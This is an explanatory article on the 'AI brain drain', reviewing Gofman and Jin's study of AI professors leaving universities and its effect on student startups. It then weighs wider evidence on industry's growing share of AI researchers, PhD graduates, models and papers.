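# Gofman and Jin's AI brain drain findings and the evidence on industry's dominance of AI research

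## Gofman and Jin's study of AI professors who left universities

Since the early 2010s, much artificial intelligence (AI) research has moved from universities to companies, and many professors have moved with it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, the finance economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin (2024) use the term "AI brain drain" to describe tenured or tenure-track AI professors leaving a university, fully or partly, for a firm or their own startup. Professors train new researchers, publish their findings and can examine a company's AI systems without working for it, so universities could lose several things when they leave. Gofman and Jin measured one of these, the companies that students later founded.

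A tenured professor holds a permanent post that the university can end only for a serious reason. An assistant professor on the tenure track is working towards such a post and has to leave if the university denies tenure. Deep learning is the technique behind most of today's AI. It uses neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple calculations and learn from huge numbers of examples by adjusting the numbers in those layers. This takes a lot of compute, the computing power that researchers need to train, run or study AI models.

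Until about 2010 the technology industry largely ignored neural networks, according to Metz (2019), a *New York Times* report on the first draft of the study. Then the internet supplied examples to train them on, and new chips made the training faster. In 2012 a neural network running on graphics chips won the ImageNet Challenge, an annual contest in recognizing what pictures show, with a far lower error rate than the runner-up. In *The AI brain drain*, Gofman (2021) treats that contest as the turning point. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a startup from his laboratory and moved to the firm with two of his graduate students. Few people knew neural networks well, and many of those who did held university posts. Firms could offer them millions of dollars, as well as data and compute that universities could not match.

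### Counting the departures

The article appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in February 2024. The detailed figures below come from a July 2022 manuscript, Gofman and Jin (2022), which describes the data and regressions at length. The published abstract reports the same main findings.

No register of departing professors existed, so Gofman and Jin built one by hand from LinkedIn. They searched for profiles that combined the word "Professor" with terms such as "machine learning", and looked up 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or sat on committees for three large AI conferences. This gave them 14,532 profiles, which fell to 4,086 after they removed adjuncts and others who had never been on the tenure track. They then looked for professors who had switched to a company or added a company post, and used the start date of the industry job as the date of departure.

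Gofman and Jin found 211 departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 went to firms and 62 founded AI startups. There were 141 full departures and 70 partial ones, in which the professor kept a university affiliation. Tenured professors accounted for 143 of the 211. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018, and the professors who left in 2018 had on average received 19% of all citations to AI professors at their universities. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, more than any other firm. Carnegie Mellon University lost 16, all of them tenured. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used an earlier version of these counts. The counts do not subtract professors who later returned to their universities, and a Google spokesman told Metz that many did.

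Losing one professor matters less to a large department than to a small one, so Gofman and Jin divided each year's departures by the number of AI professors at the university. They took that number from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications. They then averaged the ratio over three periods before a student's graduation: one to three years before, four to six years before, and the whole six years. For example, if a university with seven AI professors, the average in the sample, loses one, its ratio that year is 1/7, or 0.143. If no one leaves in the year before or the year after, its three-year average is 0.048.

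Gofman and Jin took their outcome data from Crunchbase, a database of startups. They identified 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded a total of 432 AI startups. They compared these founders with 1,531 people from the same universities who founded other information technology startups.

### Fewer founders, less money

The main regression, a statistical model that relates one quantity to several others at once, has this form:

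ln(1 + AI founders) = university effect + year effect + β × brain drain + φ × department rank + error

Each of the 756 observations covers one university's graduates in one year. The university fixed effect, a separate constant for each university, controls for lasting differences between universities, such as Stanford's location next to Silicon Valley. The year effect controls for whatever affected all universities alike, including the class of 2018 having had less time to start companies than the class of 2010. With these controls, β measures whether a university produced fewer AI founders than was usual for it, and for that year, after losing a larger share of its AI professors.

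When tenured AI professors left four to six years before students graduated, fewer of those students became AI founders (β = −3.901). The manuscript calculates the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in these departures. The standard deviation, which measures how far observations typically lie from their average, is 0.012. Multiplying it by β gives −0.047, or nearly 5% fewer AI founders. Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect.

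A second regression covers money. It takes 238 pairs of founder and AI startup and asks how much the startup raised in its early rounds. Here the coefficient for the same departures is −18.92, and because the outcome is a logarithm the percentage comes from an exponential:

1 − exp(−18.92 × 0.012) = 1 − exp(−0.227) = 1 − 0.797 ≈ 0.20

A one-standard-deviation rise in departures of tenured AI professors is associated with about 20% less early funding for AI startups. For the average startup in the sample, which raised $8.32 million at that stage, that is $1.66 million less.

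One standard deviation is an odd unit here, though, because at a university with seven AI professors it amounts to a quarter of a professor. In most university-years, nobody had left. If one tenured professor leaves such a university, the measure rises by about four standard deviations, and the funding coefficient implies a 59% fall in funding. (This calculation uses the manuscript's figures, but Gofman and Jin do not make it.) When they replaced the ratio with a yes-or-no variable, the coefficient was −0.632, which still implies 47% less funding. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because it is hard to believe that one departure halves the funding of startups founded years later by people who mostly never met the professor.

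### What "5% fewer founders" means

The 5% fall for founders is a fall in *one plus the number of founders*. Most university-years have no AI founder, and zero has no logarithm, so the regression adds one to every count. The average university-year has 0.667 founders. Five percent of 1.667 is about 0.08 founders, which is roughly 13% of 0.667. This percentage, too, is calculated from the manuscript's averages and does not appear in the manuscript. The calculation uses a formula from Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022). *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* shows that a coefficient on ln(1 + y) understates the percentage change in y by the factor y/(1 + y). That factor is 0.4 at the average count. It would be 0.91 at a university with ten founders a year, where the two percentages would be nearly the same.

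Even the 13% figure is only a rough correction. Cohn and colleagues argue that such a coefficient can't be converted into any economically meaningful quantity and can have the wrong sign. When they reran regressions from six published finance papers with a Poisson model, which is designed for counts and accepts zeros, the sign changed in three of the six.

As Chen and Roth (2022) explain in *Logs with zeros?*, the problem arises because no percentage describes an increase from zero, such as the step from zero founders to one. The method has to give that step some weight, and the weight depends on the units. If the treatment changes how often the outcome is zero, a researcher can obtain an effect of any size by rescaling the outcome. The proof also covers the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves like the logarithm for large numbers and accepts zero. Gofman and Jin use this function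 as their alternative to ln(1 + founders), so their robustness check has the same problem it was meant to address. The July 2022 manuscript has no Poisson regression. The objection doesn't apply to the funding result, because every startup in that regression had raised some money.

### Did the departures cause the decline?

Professors do not leave at random, and Gofman and Jin acknowledge that they could not randomly assign departures. They favor a knowledge-transfer explanation, in which students learn less advanced AI after professors leave, so fewer of them can spot a use for a new technique, build a product around it, or tell which job applicants really understand the field. They did not observe what students learned, so their case rests on ruling out other explanations, and some of their tests are much stronger than others.

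The estimates for tenured professors are below, with standard errors in brackets. Each true value plausibly lies within about two standard errors of its estimate.

| Tenured departures | AI founders | Other IT founders | AI startup funding | Other IT startup funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 years before graduation | −3.901 (1.065) | −2.998 (2.385) | −18.920 (5.821) | 0.225 (4.843) |
| 1–3 years before graduation | −0.823 (0.578) | −0.136 (1.254) | −7.902 (3.600) | 5.019 (3.393) |

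A separate problem at the university or in its city, such as a budget crisis, might have both driven professors away and discouraged startups. In that case, startups outside AI should suffer as well. The manuscript reports no significant effect on them and concludes that such shocks are unlikely. This is weak evidence for the number of founders. The estimate for other IT founders is −2.998, close to the −3.901 for AI founders, and its standard error is so large that the data fit an equally large effect as well as they fit no effect. The funding comparison is much stronger evidence, because the estimates are 0.225 outside AI and −18.920 for AI, a gap that is hard to attribute to noise.

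Gofman and Jin also considered whether professors take their best students with them into the firm or the new startup, so that those students never found companies of their own. But the larger effect on the number of founders comes from professors who left four to six years before the students graduated, usually before those students had arrived. Gofman and Jin concede that professors could hire from their old department years later, after a promotion or a funding round. They checked whether students founded fewer companies when the departed professors' own startups had raised more money, and found no significant relation.

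The timing argument is weaker for funding. Gofman and Jin write in the manuscript's introduction that departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, but their table reports a coefficient of −7.902, significant at the 5% level, which they translate into a 17% loss. Their explanation is that master's programs last only a year or two, so even a recent departure can come before a master's student enrolls. When master's graduates are excluded, the coefficient is no longer significant, but it grows in size from −7.9 to −11.1, and the standard error more than doubles in a sample of 138. The loss of significance seems to reflect lower precision and is little evidence on whether the effect disappeared.

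The deep-learning result is the best evidence for the knowledge-transfer explanation. The coefficient is −9.066 for deep-learning professors and −1.462, not significant, for the rest. If students had mainly learned leadership or general programming from the departed professors, the professors' area of AI should not have mattered. The effect of losing deep-learning professors was also significant among founders with master's degrees and PhDs but not among those with only a bachelor's degree, who would have taken fewer advanced classes. These results do not rule out an explanation based on job offers. Deep learning was also the skill that firms were hiring for, so students from strong deep-learning groups may have had better alternatives to founding a startup.

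Gofman and Jin consider one version of this rival explanation, in which a professor's move alerts recruiters to the talent at a university. They argue against it on the grounds that the effect was concentrated in the ten top-ranked computer science departments, where a signal should matter least because recruiters already knew about them. At other universities the coefficient on tenured departures was −0.652, indistinguishable from zero. The ln(1 + founders) formula exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because it shrinks the effect most where founders are rarest, but it probably doesn't account for all of it. The argument may not rule out the rival explanation, though, because a firm that puts a famous professor in charge of a laboratory may recruit more heavily from that professor's old department, however well known the department already was. The result also limits the study's finding mainly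 to a handful of leading departments.

Good applicants may have gone elsewhere once they saw the professors leave. To test this, Gofman and Jin tracked 424 winners of prestigious PhD fellowships from 11 programs and found that universities enrolled no fewer of them after losing AI professors. This is a sensible check on doctoral students, but only 26% of the AI founders had PhDs, while 34% had master's degrees, and the test doesn't cover master's applicants.

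A departing professor can also no longer introduce founders to investors. Gofman and Jin reason that professors know local investors best, so losing these introductions should hurt startups in the university's own city most. They report the opposite, with a coefficient of −2.811 for founders who set up elsewhere and −2.145 for founders who stayed. But the ln(1 + founders) problem affects this comparison. Only 13% of AI founders stayed in the city, so the average count of local founders is tiny, and the same conversion as before turns the two coefficients into falls of very roughly 9% for founders elsewhere and 32% for local ones. Local founders therefore seem to have been hit harder in proportion. Conversions at such low averages are too crude to prove that lost investor connections, or trouble in the city, played a part, but they remove most of the reason for ruling out these explanations.

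### Gaps in the data

Gofman and Jin's LinkedIn data do not include every AI professor. When they compared the profiles with the faculty lists of four universities, they found 78% of the AI professors at Stanford, 70% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 65% at the University of Texas at Austin and 73% at the University of California, San Diego, an average of about 71%. Many of the missing professors had no profile. The faculty totals come from publication records, which do not have this gap, so the ratio of departures to faculty probably understates departures. Random omissions would tend to obscure the estimated effect more than create one, but professors who moved to industry may well be more likely to keep a profile than those who stayed.

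The strongest results come from departures four to six years before students graduated. Because the students graduated between 2010 and 2018, those departures took place between 2004 and 2014, when few professors were leaving. The estimates include none of the 40 professors who left in 2018, and they include those who left in 2017 only through the 2018 graduates, in the window where the effect on founders was weakest. Any claim that the later wave of departures did similar harm is therefore an extrapolation.

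Joshua Graff Zivin, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told Metz that students who do not start firms may still work in AI in other ways, so a shortage of startups does not necessarily mean a shortage of people who know AI. Gofman made a stronger claim in the same report ("The knowledge transfer is lost, and because of that, so is innovation") and wrote in 2021 that society might be giving up long-term growth for short-term benefits. The manuscript makes more cautious claims and leaves both the short-term economic gains from the departures and their long-term effect on welfare to future research.

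### Partial departures and replacements

In 2021, Gofman reported that partial departures, in which professors kept a university affiliation, did more harm than full ones. This finding bears directly on what a university can do. The study's first draft then covered 363 founders of 177 startups, and he was preparing an update. He called the result surprising, and it fits poorly with the simplest version of the knowledge-transfer explanation, since a professor who keeps an affiliation can presumably still teach somebody something. Gofman suggested that such professors are distracted, that they hold a post the university could otherwise fill, and that the most prominent professors are the most likely to leave only partially.

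Gofman and Jin also found that the damage to startup formation grew when a university replaced a fully departed professor with someone untenured or from a lower-ranked institution. When the successor had similar credentials, they found no measurable effect. If that holds, the harm comes from the difficulty of hiring an equal, and a departure does little harm to startup formation at a university that can still hire one.

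It is unclear whether this holds. The July 2022 manuscript records which departures were full and which were partial but does not compare their effects, and it has no test of replacements. The published abstract mentions neither. Both results may have been dropped because the larger sample did not support them, or because referees wanted a shorter paper. Until someone repeats the tests, the results are little more than a lead worth following.

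## Industry's share of AI graduates, models and papers

Departing professors are a small part of a wider movement of AI research into companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson tried to measure the whole movement in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023). They argue that firms have come to dominate the inputs to AI research (data, skilled people and compute) and now its outputs too. They restated the case for policymakers in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*, a follow-up for the Brookings Institution.

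### From inputs to outputs

Companies collect data as they serve customers. WhatsApp's users, for example, sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Companies also hired almost 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and their hiring of AI professors rose eightfold after 2006. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used the size of image-recognition models as a rough measure of compute and found that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than universities' in 2021.

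They attribute industry's dominance to money. In 2021, non-defense US government agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, and the European Commission planned to spend about $1.2 billion. Industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The comparison includes only two public funders, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

In 2020, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry co-author, up from 22% in 2000. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The article also covers 20 benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare their models. Firms, alone or with a university, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

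A paper with five university authors and one from Google counts as an industry paper, yet even in 2020 about 62% of papers had no industry author. The figure for models covers only the ten largest, where compute matters most and universities are least able to compete. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used size because it was then a fair guide to capability, but the result applies to the most expensive end of the field. They also show that inputs and outputs rose over the same years, but they don't test statistically whether one caused the other. A causal link is easy to believe for the largest models, which nobody can train without the compute, but less obvious for conference papers.

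These figures are several years old. *Stanford HAI releases the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a summary of the annual statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), states that industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. The earlier 96% figure covered the ten largest models, which are a different group from "notable" models, so the lower percentage does not show that universities have regained ground.

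Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that AI lacks the division of labor found in many sciences, where universities do the basic research and companies turn it into products. In 2017, for example, Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. This was an advance in basic research that companies put into their own models almost at once. Industry's dominance might not matter much in sciences that divide the work, but in AI the firms that dominate applied research can also steer basic research. The Brookings follow-up cites evidence that company researchers concentrate on deep learning that needs large amounts of data, at the expense of ethical questions and uses such as health care.

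Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want academics to have enough capability to help audit or monitor industry's models, or to produce alternative models designed with the public interest in mind. They do not seek a particular share of AI research for universities. As an example of an audit, they cite 2018 work by Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, which documented racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems.

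By that standard, most of the article's own figures are indirect evidence. If industry is growing faster than universities, universities' share of the field can shrink while the number of academics able to audit a model stays the same or grows. Shares therefore can't show whether universities have enough capacity, which would require measuring the people, compute and access that an audit needs.

### One count of departing professors, or two?

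The eightfold rise in faculty hiring may come from Gofman and Jin's own count of departures, which reached 40 in 2018, so it may not be independent support for their findings. Neither the main text of the *Science* article nor the text of the Brookings follow-up gives a source for the series, though the follow-up credits its PhD data to the Computing Research Association and cites Gofman and Jin on startups. The chart in *Science* runs from 2006 to 2018, and Gofman and Jin's data also stop in 2018, but this is only circumstantial evidence of a shared source.

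The AI Index has published similar numbers. The 2019 edition, as summarized in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2019 AI report tracks profound growth*, reported over 40 departures in 2018, 15 in 2012 and none in 2004. The 2021 edition, which used an earlier version of Gofman and Jin's data, reported 42 for 2018. These counts may therefore all come from Gofman and Jin's list, so their agreement should not count as confirmation unless the *Science* series has a different source.

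The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* adds data for 2019, which Gofman and Jin's study leaves out. Departures fell to 33 that year after an earlier rise, though one lower year does not establish a trend. Of those who left, 28 were tenured professors.

### Where new AI PhDs go

The PhD figures have a much clearer source, the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends every year to departments in the United States and Canada that grant computing doctorates. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) describes it as the main source on the employment of computing PhDs and puts its average response rate among US institutions at 73%. Departments, rather than graduates, answer the survey, and they don't always know where their former students went.

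A PhD destination share is the percentage of new AI PhDs who take a first job in industry, academia or government. Published shares for the same year can differ by several points. The 2019 edition of the AI Index put industry's share at over 60% for 2018. The 48% in the 2021 edition is the relative growth in industry's share, from 44.4% in 2010 to 65.7% in 2019. It is easy to mistake for the 2019 share, which would make the two editions appear to contradict each other.

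The remaining differences come from the denominator. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the number of graduates behind each year's share. In 2019, 180 new AI PhDs went to industry, 65 to academia and 4 to government:

180 ÷ (180 + 65 + 4) = 180 ÷ 249 = 72.3%

But the 2021 edition had 65.7% for the same year. The difference is the graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in the survey's "other" category. If there were 25 of them, the total becomes 274:

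180 ÷ 274 = 65.7%

Dividing the 65 academics by the same total gives 23.7%, the academic share in the 2021 edition. The calculation works for other years too. The table's "other" column is calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Other | Industry share without "other" | Industry share with "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 25 | 72.3% | 65.7% |
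| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 17 | 69.4% | 65.4% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 17 | 65.2% | 62.7% |

Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* counts only new PhDs with jobs in one of the three sectors, while Stanford HAI's figure of 65.4% for 2021 also includes those without such jobs. The "almost 70%" in the *Science* article matches the narrower method, since 153 of the 219 graduates with jobs in the three sectors went to industry in 2020. By that method, the share fell from 72.3% in 2019 to 69.9% in 2020. Comparing the *Science* figure with the 65.7% for 2019, which uses the broader method, would wrongly suggest a rise of about four points.

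Graduates whose destinations are unknown could affect industry's share far more than the "other" category. The Computing Research Association's newest survey lists 2,093 new PhDs from US departments in all computing fields. Departments knew what 1,515 of them were doing, and 935 of those, or 61.7%, were in industry. Industry's true share would be 44.7% if none of the remaining 578 went to industry, and 72.3% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but that range is much wider than a change of three or four points from one year to the next.

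Among AI PhDs with jobs in the three sectors, industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, the latest year with figures for AI alone. Stanford HAI writes that this challenges the narrative of a "brain drain". The number of graduates entering industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145, which accounts for most of the overall growth. Stanford HAI's chapter highlights mistakenly describe industry's share, rather than the number, as flat.

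This shift towards academia is real, but it doesn't show that the brain drain has ended. Gofman and Jin studied professors who leave, and a university can gain new PhDs while it loses senior staff. An academic first job may also be a temporary research post. The shift may already be reversing. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers degrees from the 2024–25 academic year, includes figures for a fixed group of 63 departments. Industry's share of all computing PhDs from those departments fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. If AI graduates followed the same pattern, most of the shift towards academia lasted about two years.

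### Too few people or too few posts

A shortage of faculty posts, rather than a lack of interest, may explain why fewer than a third of AI PhDs go into academia. *AI Faculty Shortages*, a 2022 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, examines why faculty numbers have not kept up with student numbers. Between 2011 and 2020, the number of computer science students in the surveyed US departments tripled, from 60,661 to 182,262, while the number of faculty grew by 43% and tenure-track faculty by only 27%. CSET considers whether companies hire professors away, new PhDs avoid academia, or universities create too few posts, and favors the last explanation.

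Much of the case rests on what PhDs say they want. In a 2020 survey of 398 AI doctoral students, 71% were interested in a research career at a university and 90% in one in industry. In CSET's own survey of 254 AI PhD graduates, 74% were likely to consider academic careers and 68% jobs at large companies. These answers show that academia still appeals to them, but they are weaker evidence of what people will do, because someone can be interested in both careers and still take the one that pays several times more.

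The hiring data are better evidence. From 2008 on, departments filled 70 to 80% of their tenure-track openings within a year, even after companies began investing heavily in AI around 2012. If candidates had become scarce, that share should have fallen. AI posts did not look especially hard to fill, either. In 2019, AI, machine learning and data mining made up about 18% of advertised posts and 26% of hires. CSET concedes one flaw in using the share of openings filled. If two universities each hire a professor from the other, both searches succeed, but the country has no more professors than before. Stanford HAI's figures on total hiring avoid some of this problem. North American computing departments hired 733 faculty in 2012 and only 710 in 2021, despite the boom in students.

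This is consistent with Gofman and Jin's main result. They studied students' startups, while CSET asked why the country has too few people to teach computing. Faculty departures can seriously damage a few leading departments and still explain little of a national shortage. CSET cites both the startup finding and the early draft's result on weaker replacements as evidence that departures harm students.

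CSET found little evidence that more AI faculty were leaving for industry, whereas Gofman and Jin's count rises steeply. Gofman and Jin have the more relevant data on this trend, because CSET relied on the Taulbee Survey, which covers all of computer science. In that survey, between 11% and 18% of departing faculty went to industry each year for nearly two decades. Forty AI professors in a year are few among more than 6,000 faculty, so a sharp rise in AI departures could easily go unnoticed in the total. A department may also not report a loss when a professor takes an industry post and keeps a university affiliation, as a third of Gofman and Jin's professors did. CSET found no significant rise in moves from full-time to part-time work, which is some reassurance on this point, though a professor on long leave might not appear in that figure either.

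The surveys also count a filled post as a success whether the new hire is a leading deep-learning researcher or a beginner. Gofman and Jin's knowledge-transfer explanation depends on that difference. CSET therefore has strong evidence on whether universities can find someone to teach AI, but little on whether they can replace the expertise they lose.

Newer figures support CSET's finding that industry takes few professors. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, which covers 2025, departures to industry made up 7.5% of reported faculty losses across computing. Retirements accounted for 39% and moves to other academic posts for 38%. Departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professor posts they tried to fill, or 78%, a share similar to that in CSET's data. However, they filled only 57% of a much smaller number of associate professor posts (46), which are usually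 for more established researchers.

The same survey suggests that a lack of posts is not the whole problem. The most common reason for an unfilled position, given in 46% of responses, was that candidates had turned down the offer. Only 21% cited a failure to find anyone who met the department's hiring goals. Money for more posts would not by itself have persuaded the candidates who preferred to go elsewhere, whether to a company or to another university. Posts may still be getting scarcer. In a fixed group of 89 departments, the numbers of assistant, associate and full professors all fell in 2025, the first time since at least 2020 that every tenure-track rank shrank at once. Departments still planned to employ about 11.5% more assistant professors within a year.

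## What career records show about researchers who move to industry

Department surveys don't track people after they leave. Several newer studies follow individual researchers from job to job, showing who leaves, what they earn and how much they publish afterwards. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched researchers who had published academic papers to US Census Bureau records of their employers and pay. This let them track 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who had stopped publishing.

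### Most of the people, a third of the papers

By 2019 industry employed 68% of these researchers but accounted for only 32% of AI papers.

| Industry's share of AI | 2001 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 48% | 68% |
| Papers | 27% | 32% |
| Patents | 86% | 95% |

Dividing each sector's share of papers by its share of people gives a rough comparison of output per person:

(68 ÷ 32) ÷ (32 ÷ 68) ≈ 4.5

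An academic researcher therefore accounted for about 4.5 times as many papers as one in industry, up from about 2.5 times in 2001. This is mainly because company researchers publish less, but the definitions also widen the gap. People enter the data when they publish a first paper, and someone who wrote two AI papers as a student and has managed a software team ever since still counts as a researcher. "Industry" means every employer other than a university or college, so it includes hospitals, where many of the older researchers who left academia went. Some doctoral students are missing from the academic side because their stipends do not appear in payroll records. The 68% therefore overstates technology companies' share of active researchers, while the 32% leaves out research that companies do not publish.

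During the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Most of those who left were young. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of those 40 or over. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

After 2017, more of the young researchers who left for industry went to large incumbent firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The annual rate of these moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to all other firms stayed at 2.6%. They connect the rise to the transformer, which worked best for companies that already had huge amounts of data and compute. The age threshold may explain part of the rise, since Google turned 20 in 2018 and would then have counted as an incumbent. It probably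 doesn't explain all of the rise, because reclassifying Google should also have lowered the rate of moves to other firms.

Pay also diverged, especially at the top. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1% of earners rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. Only a couple of hundred people in the data reach the industry threshold. The gap was smaller for the top 10%, where the threshold was $517,300 in industry and $185,700 in academia.

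### What happens to a researcher's output

Akcigit and colleagues estimate the effect of joining a company with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Comparing researchers' output before and after the move would not isolate that effect, because output also changes with age and any new job disrupts work. Suppose that researchers who join companies go from three papers a year to one, while researchers who change universities go from three to two and a half. The estimated effect of joining a company is the loss of two papers minus the loss of half a paper, or one and a half fewer papers a year. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the moves.

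The comparison group in this study is AI researchers who moved from one university to another, and the model compares people of the same age and field in the same year. The two groups' trends before the move did not differ detectably. Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers, took out 530% more patents and earned 63% more than the comparison group. Akcigit and colleagues used a Poisson model for papers and patents, so those two percentages do not have the problem that affects Gofman and Jin's founder result.

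The percentage rise in patents is large mainly because these researchers rarely patented before moving. They averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the estimates amount to roughly 1.4 fewer papers and a third of a patent more a year. The patent estimate is also very imprecise. Its plausible range runs from about 120% to 1,700% more patents, while the range for papers is a fall of 57% to 71%. Patents evidently replace only a small part of the lost papers. The rest of the researchers' effort presumably goes into products and internal research, which neither measure captures.

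In a working paper discussed by the International Center for Law & Economics, Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that large firms sometimes hire top researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals. We can't tell from a fall in publications whether a researcher is idle or working on something secret.

The results on researchers' output apply to lasting moves, because the comparison included only people who spent four years in academia before moving and then stayed in industry for years.

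### Accepted and rejected authors

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used job histories from online professional profiles to follow a broader group, about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% were working three years later at one of six "top firms" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) and 26% were on the tenure track. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%.

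These trends alone don't show that firms and universities want the same people, because researchers who already preferred industry might have written more AI papers. To separate the two explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes public the referees' scores and the decision for every submission, including rejected papers. Referees score papers from 1 to 10, and a 6 means "marginally accept". Around that score, the decision depends heavily on which editor handles the paper, so similar authors can get different results partly by luck.

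The study covers about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Miserocchi and colleagues excluded those already at a top firm from the main estimates. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in referees' scores, education, publications and earlier jobs, then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. Among students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD), the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year. For people in established academic jobs, it was about 2 points.

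Weighting reduced accepted papers' lead in average score from about two points to 0.38, so part of the effect may come from accepted papers being slightly better. The result is still strong evidence that big companies recruit on the basis of published research. Among students and postdocs, the effect held mainly for men. For women in that group, acceptance raised the chance of a tenure-track post and had no lasting effect on jobs at top firms, though the yearly estimates are noisy because the group included only 728 women.

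### A thousand missing papers

The ICLR comparison concerns who gets hired, while Miserocchi and colleagues studied what happens afterwards. They compared researchers who moved to a top firm with those who took a tenure-track job. Five years later, the industry group's publications had fallen by about 57% relative to the tenure-track group's. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. Akcigit and colleagues found a similar overall drop using different job records and a different comparison group, so the finding that publications fall by more than half looks solid.

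Miserocchi and colleagues calculate from these estimates that the public literature loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, plus 1,978 in other areas of computer science, because researchers choose top firms over academic posts. They treat the number with caution because future top-firm employees were already increasing their output faster than the others before they moved. The estimate is too high if these researchers were publishing more to get hired, since the increase would have ended anyway, and too low if the increase would have continued.

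Another problem, probably a more important one, is that the calculation assumes people who joined top firms would otherwise have taken tenure-track jobs. CSET's evidence suggests that universities create too few of these jobs. If a thousand more candidates had stayed in academia, many would have competed for the same openings, and some would have displaced people who also write papers. The 1,050 is therefore probably too high an estimate of what the literature has lost, though the 57% is a reasonable estimate of how the two careers differ.

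Some of the largest declines outside AI were in robotics and computer security. Miserocchi and colleagues also point to software engineering, which develops tools for testing and verifying programs, and argue that these losses weaken independent scrutiny of AI systems. This inference is reasonable, but they counted papers by conference and did not examine how many evaluated a company's system.

### Are the remaining papers better or worse?

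Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to top firms became less likely to produce any work that others cited, but more likely to produce AI papers in the top tenth by citations. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that novelty and impact tended to fall after a move to industry. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found a rise in citations that later faded.

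These results conflict less than they seem to. An average can fall while the number of very successful papers rises, and the top firms are only part of industry. Miserocchi and colleagues' measure of high impact also matters, because it covers only researchers whose work received at least one citation. A company that lets its staff publish only their best results would raise that measure without improving its research.

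Miserocchi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Liang, Zhuang, Zou and Acuna, which found that academics were more likely to produce novel AI work and that industry researchers received more citations. That study compares the two sectors, whereas Jurowetzki and colleagues compare people before and after a move. If companies hire highly cited researchers, industry's papers can receive more citations than academia's even though each recruit's own impact declines. The two studies agree on novelty, so the loss of exploratory work is a better-supported concern than a general loss of quality.

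Studies that rely on publications miss researchers who stop publishing when they join a company. The 2021 study, for example, took each researcher's employer from the affiliation printed on their papers, so it did not record these moves. Akcigit and colleagues avoid this problem by using payroll records to count moves, but nobody can judge the novelty of work that stays secret. Unpublished work may be a growing problem, since The Logic reports that company labs have been publishing less.

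### Young leavers and tenured professors

Akcigit and colleagues' new data show that most of the researchers who leave are young, while Gofman and Jin found harm to student startups only when tenured professors left. These findings are compatible because the group that leaves most often need not be the one whose departure most affects students. Many of the young leavers are doctoral students and postdocs, who seldom design a course or run a laboratory. Akcigit and colleagues placed about 12,000 AI researchers in academia around 2020, so an exit rate of 3.4% means roughly 400 departures a year, whereas Gofman and Jin's count peaked at 40 professors.

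Losing young researchers could still do harm that Gofman and Jin's method would miss. A student who joins Google at 28 can't become a tenured professor at 40, and the effect on teaching would appear long after Gofman and Jin's data end. Older researchers' annual exit rate also rose, from 0.6% early in the period to 1.1% at the end, which fits the rise in Gofman and Jin's count.

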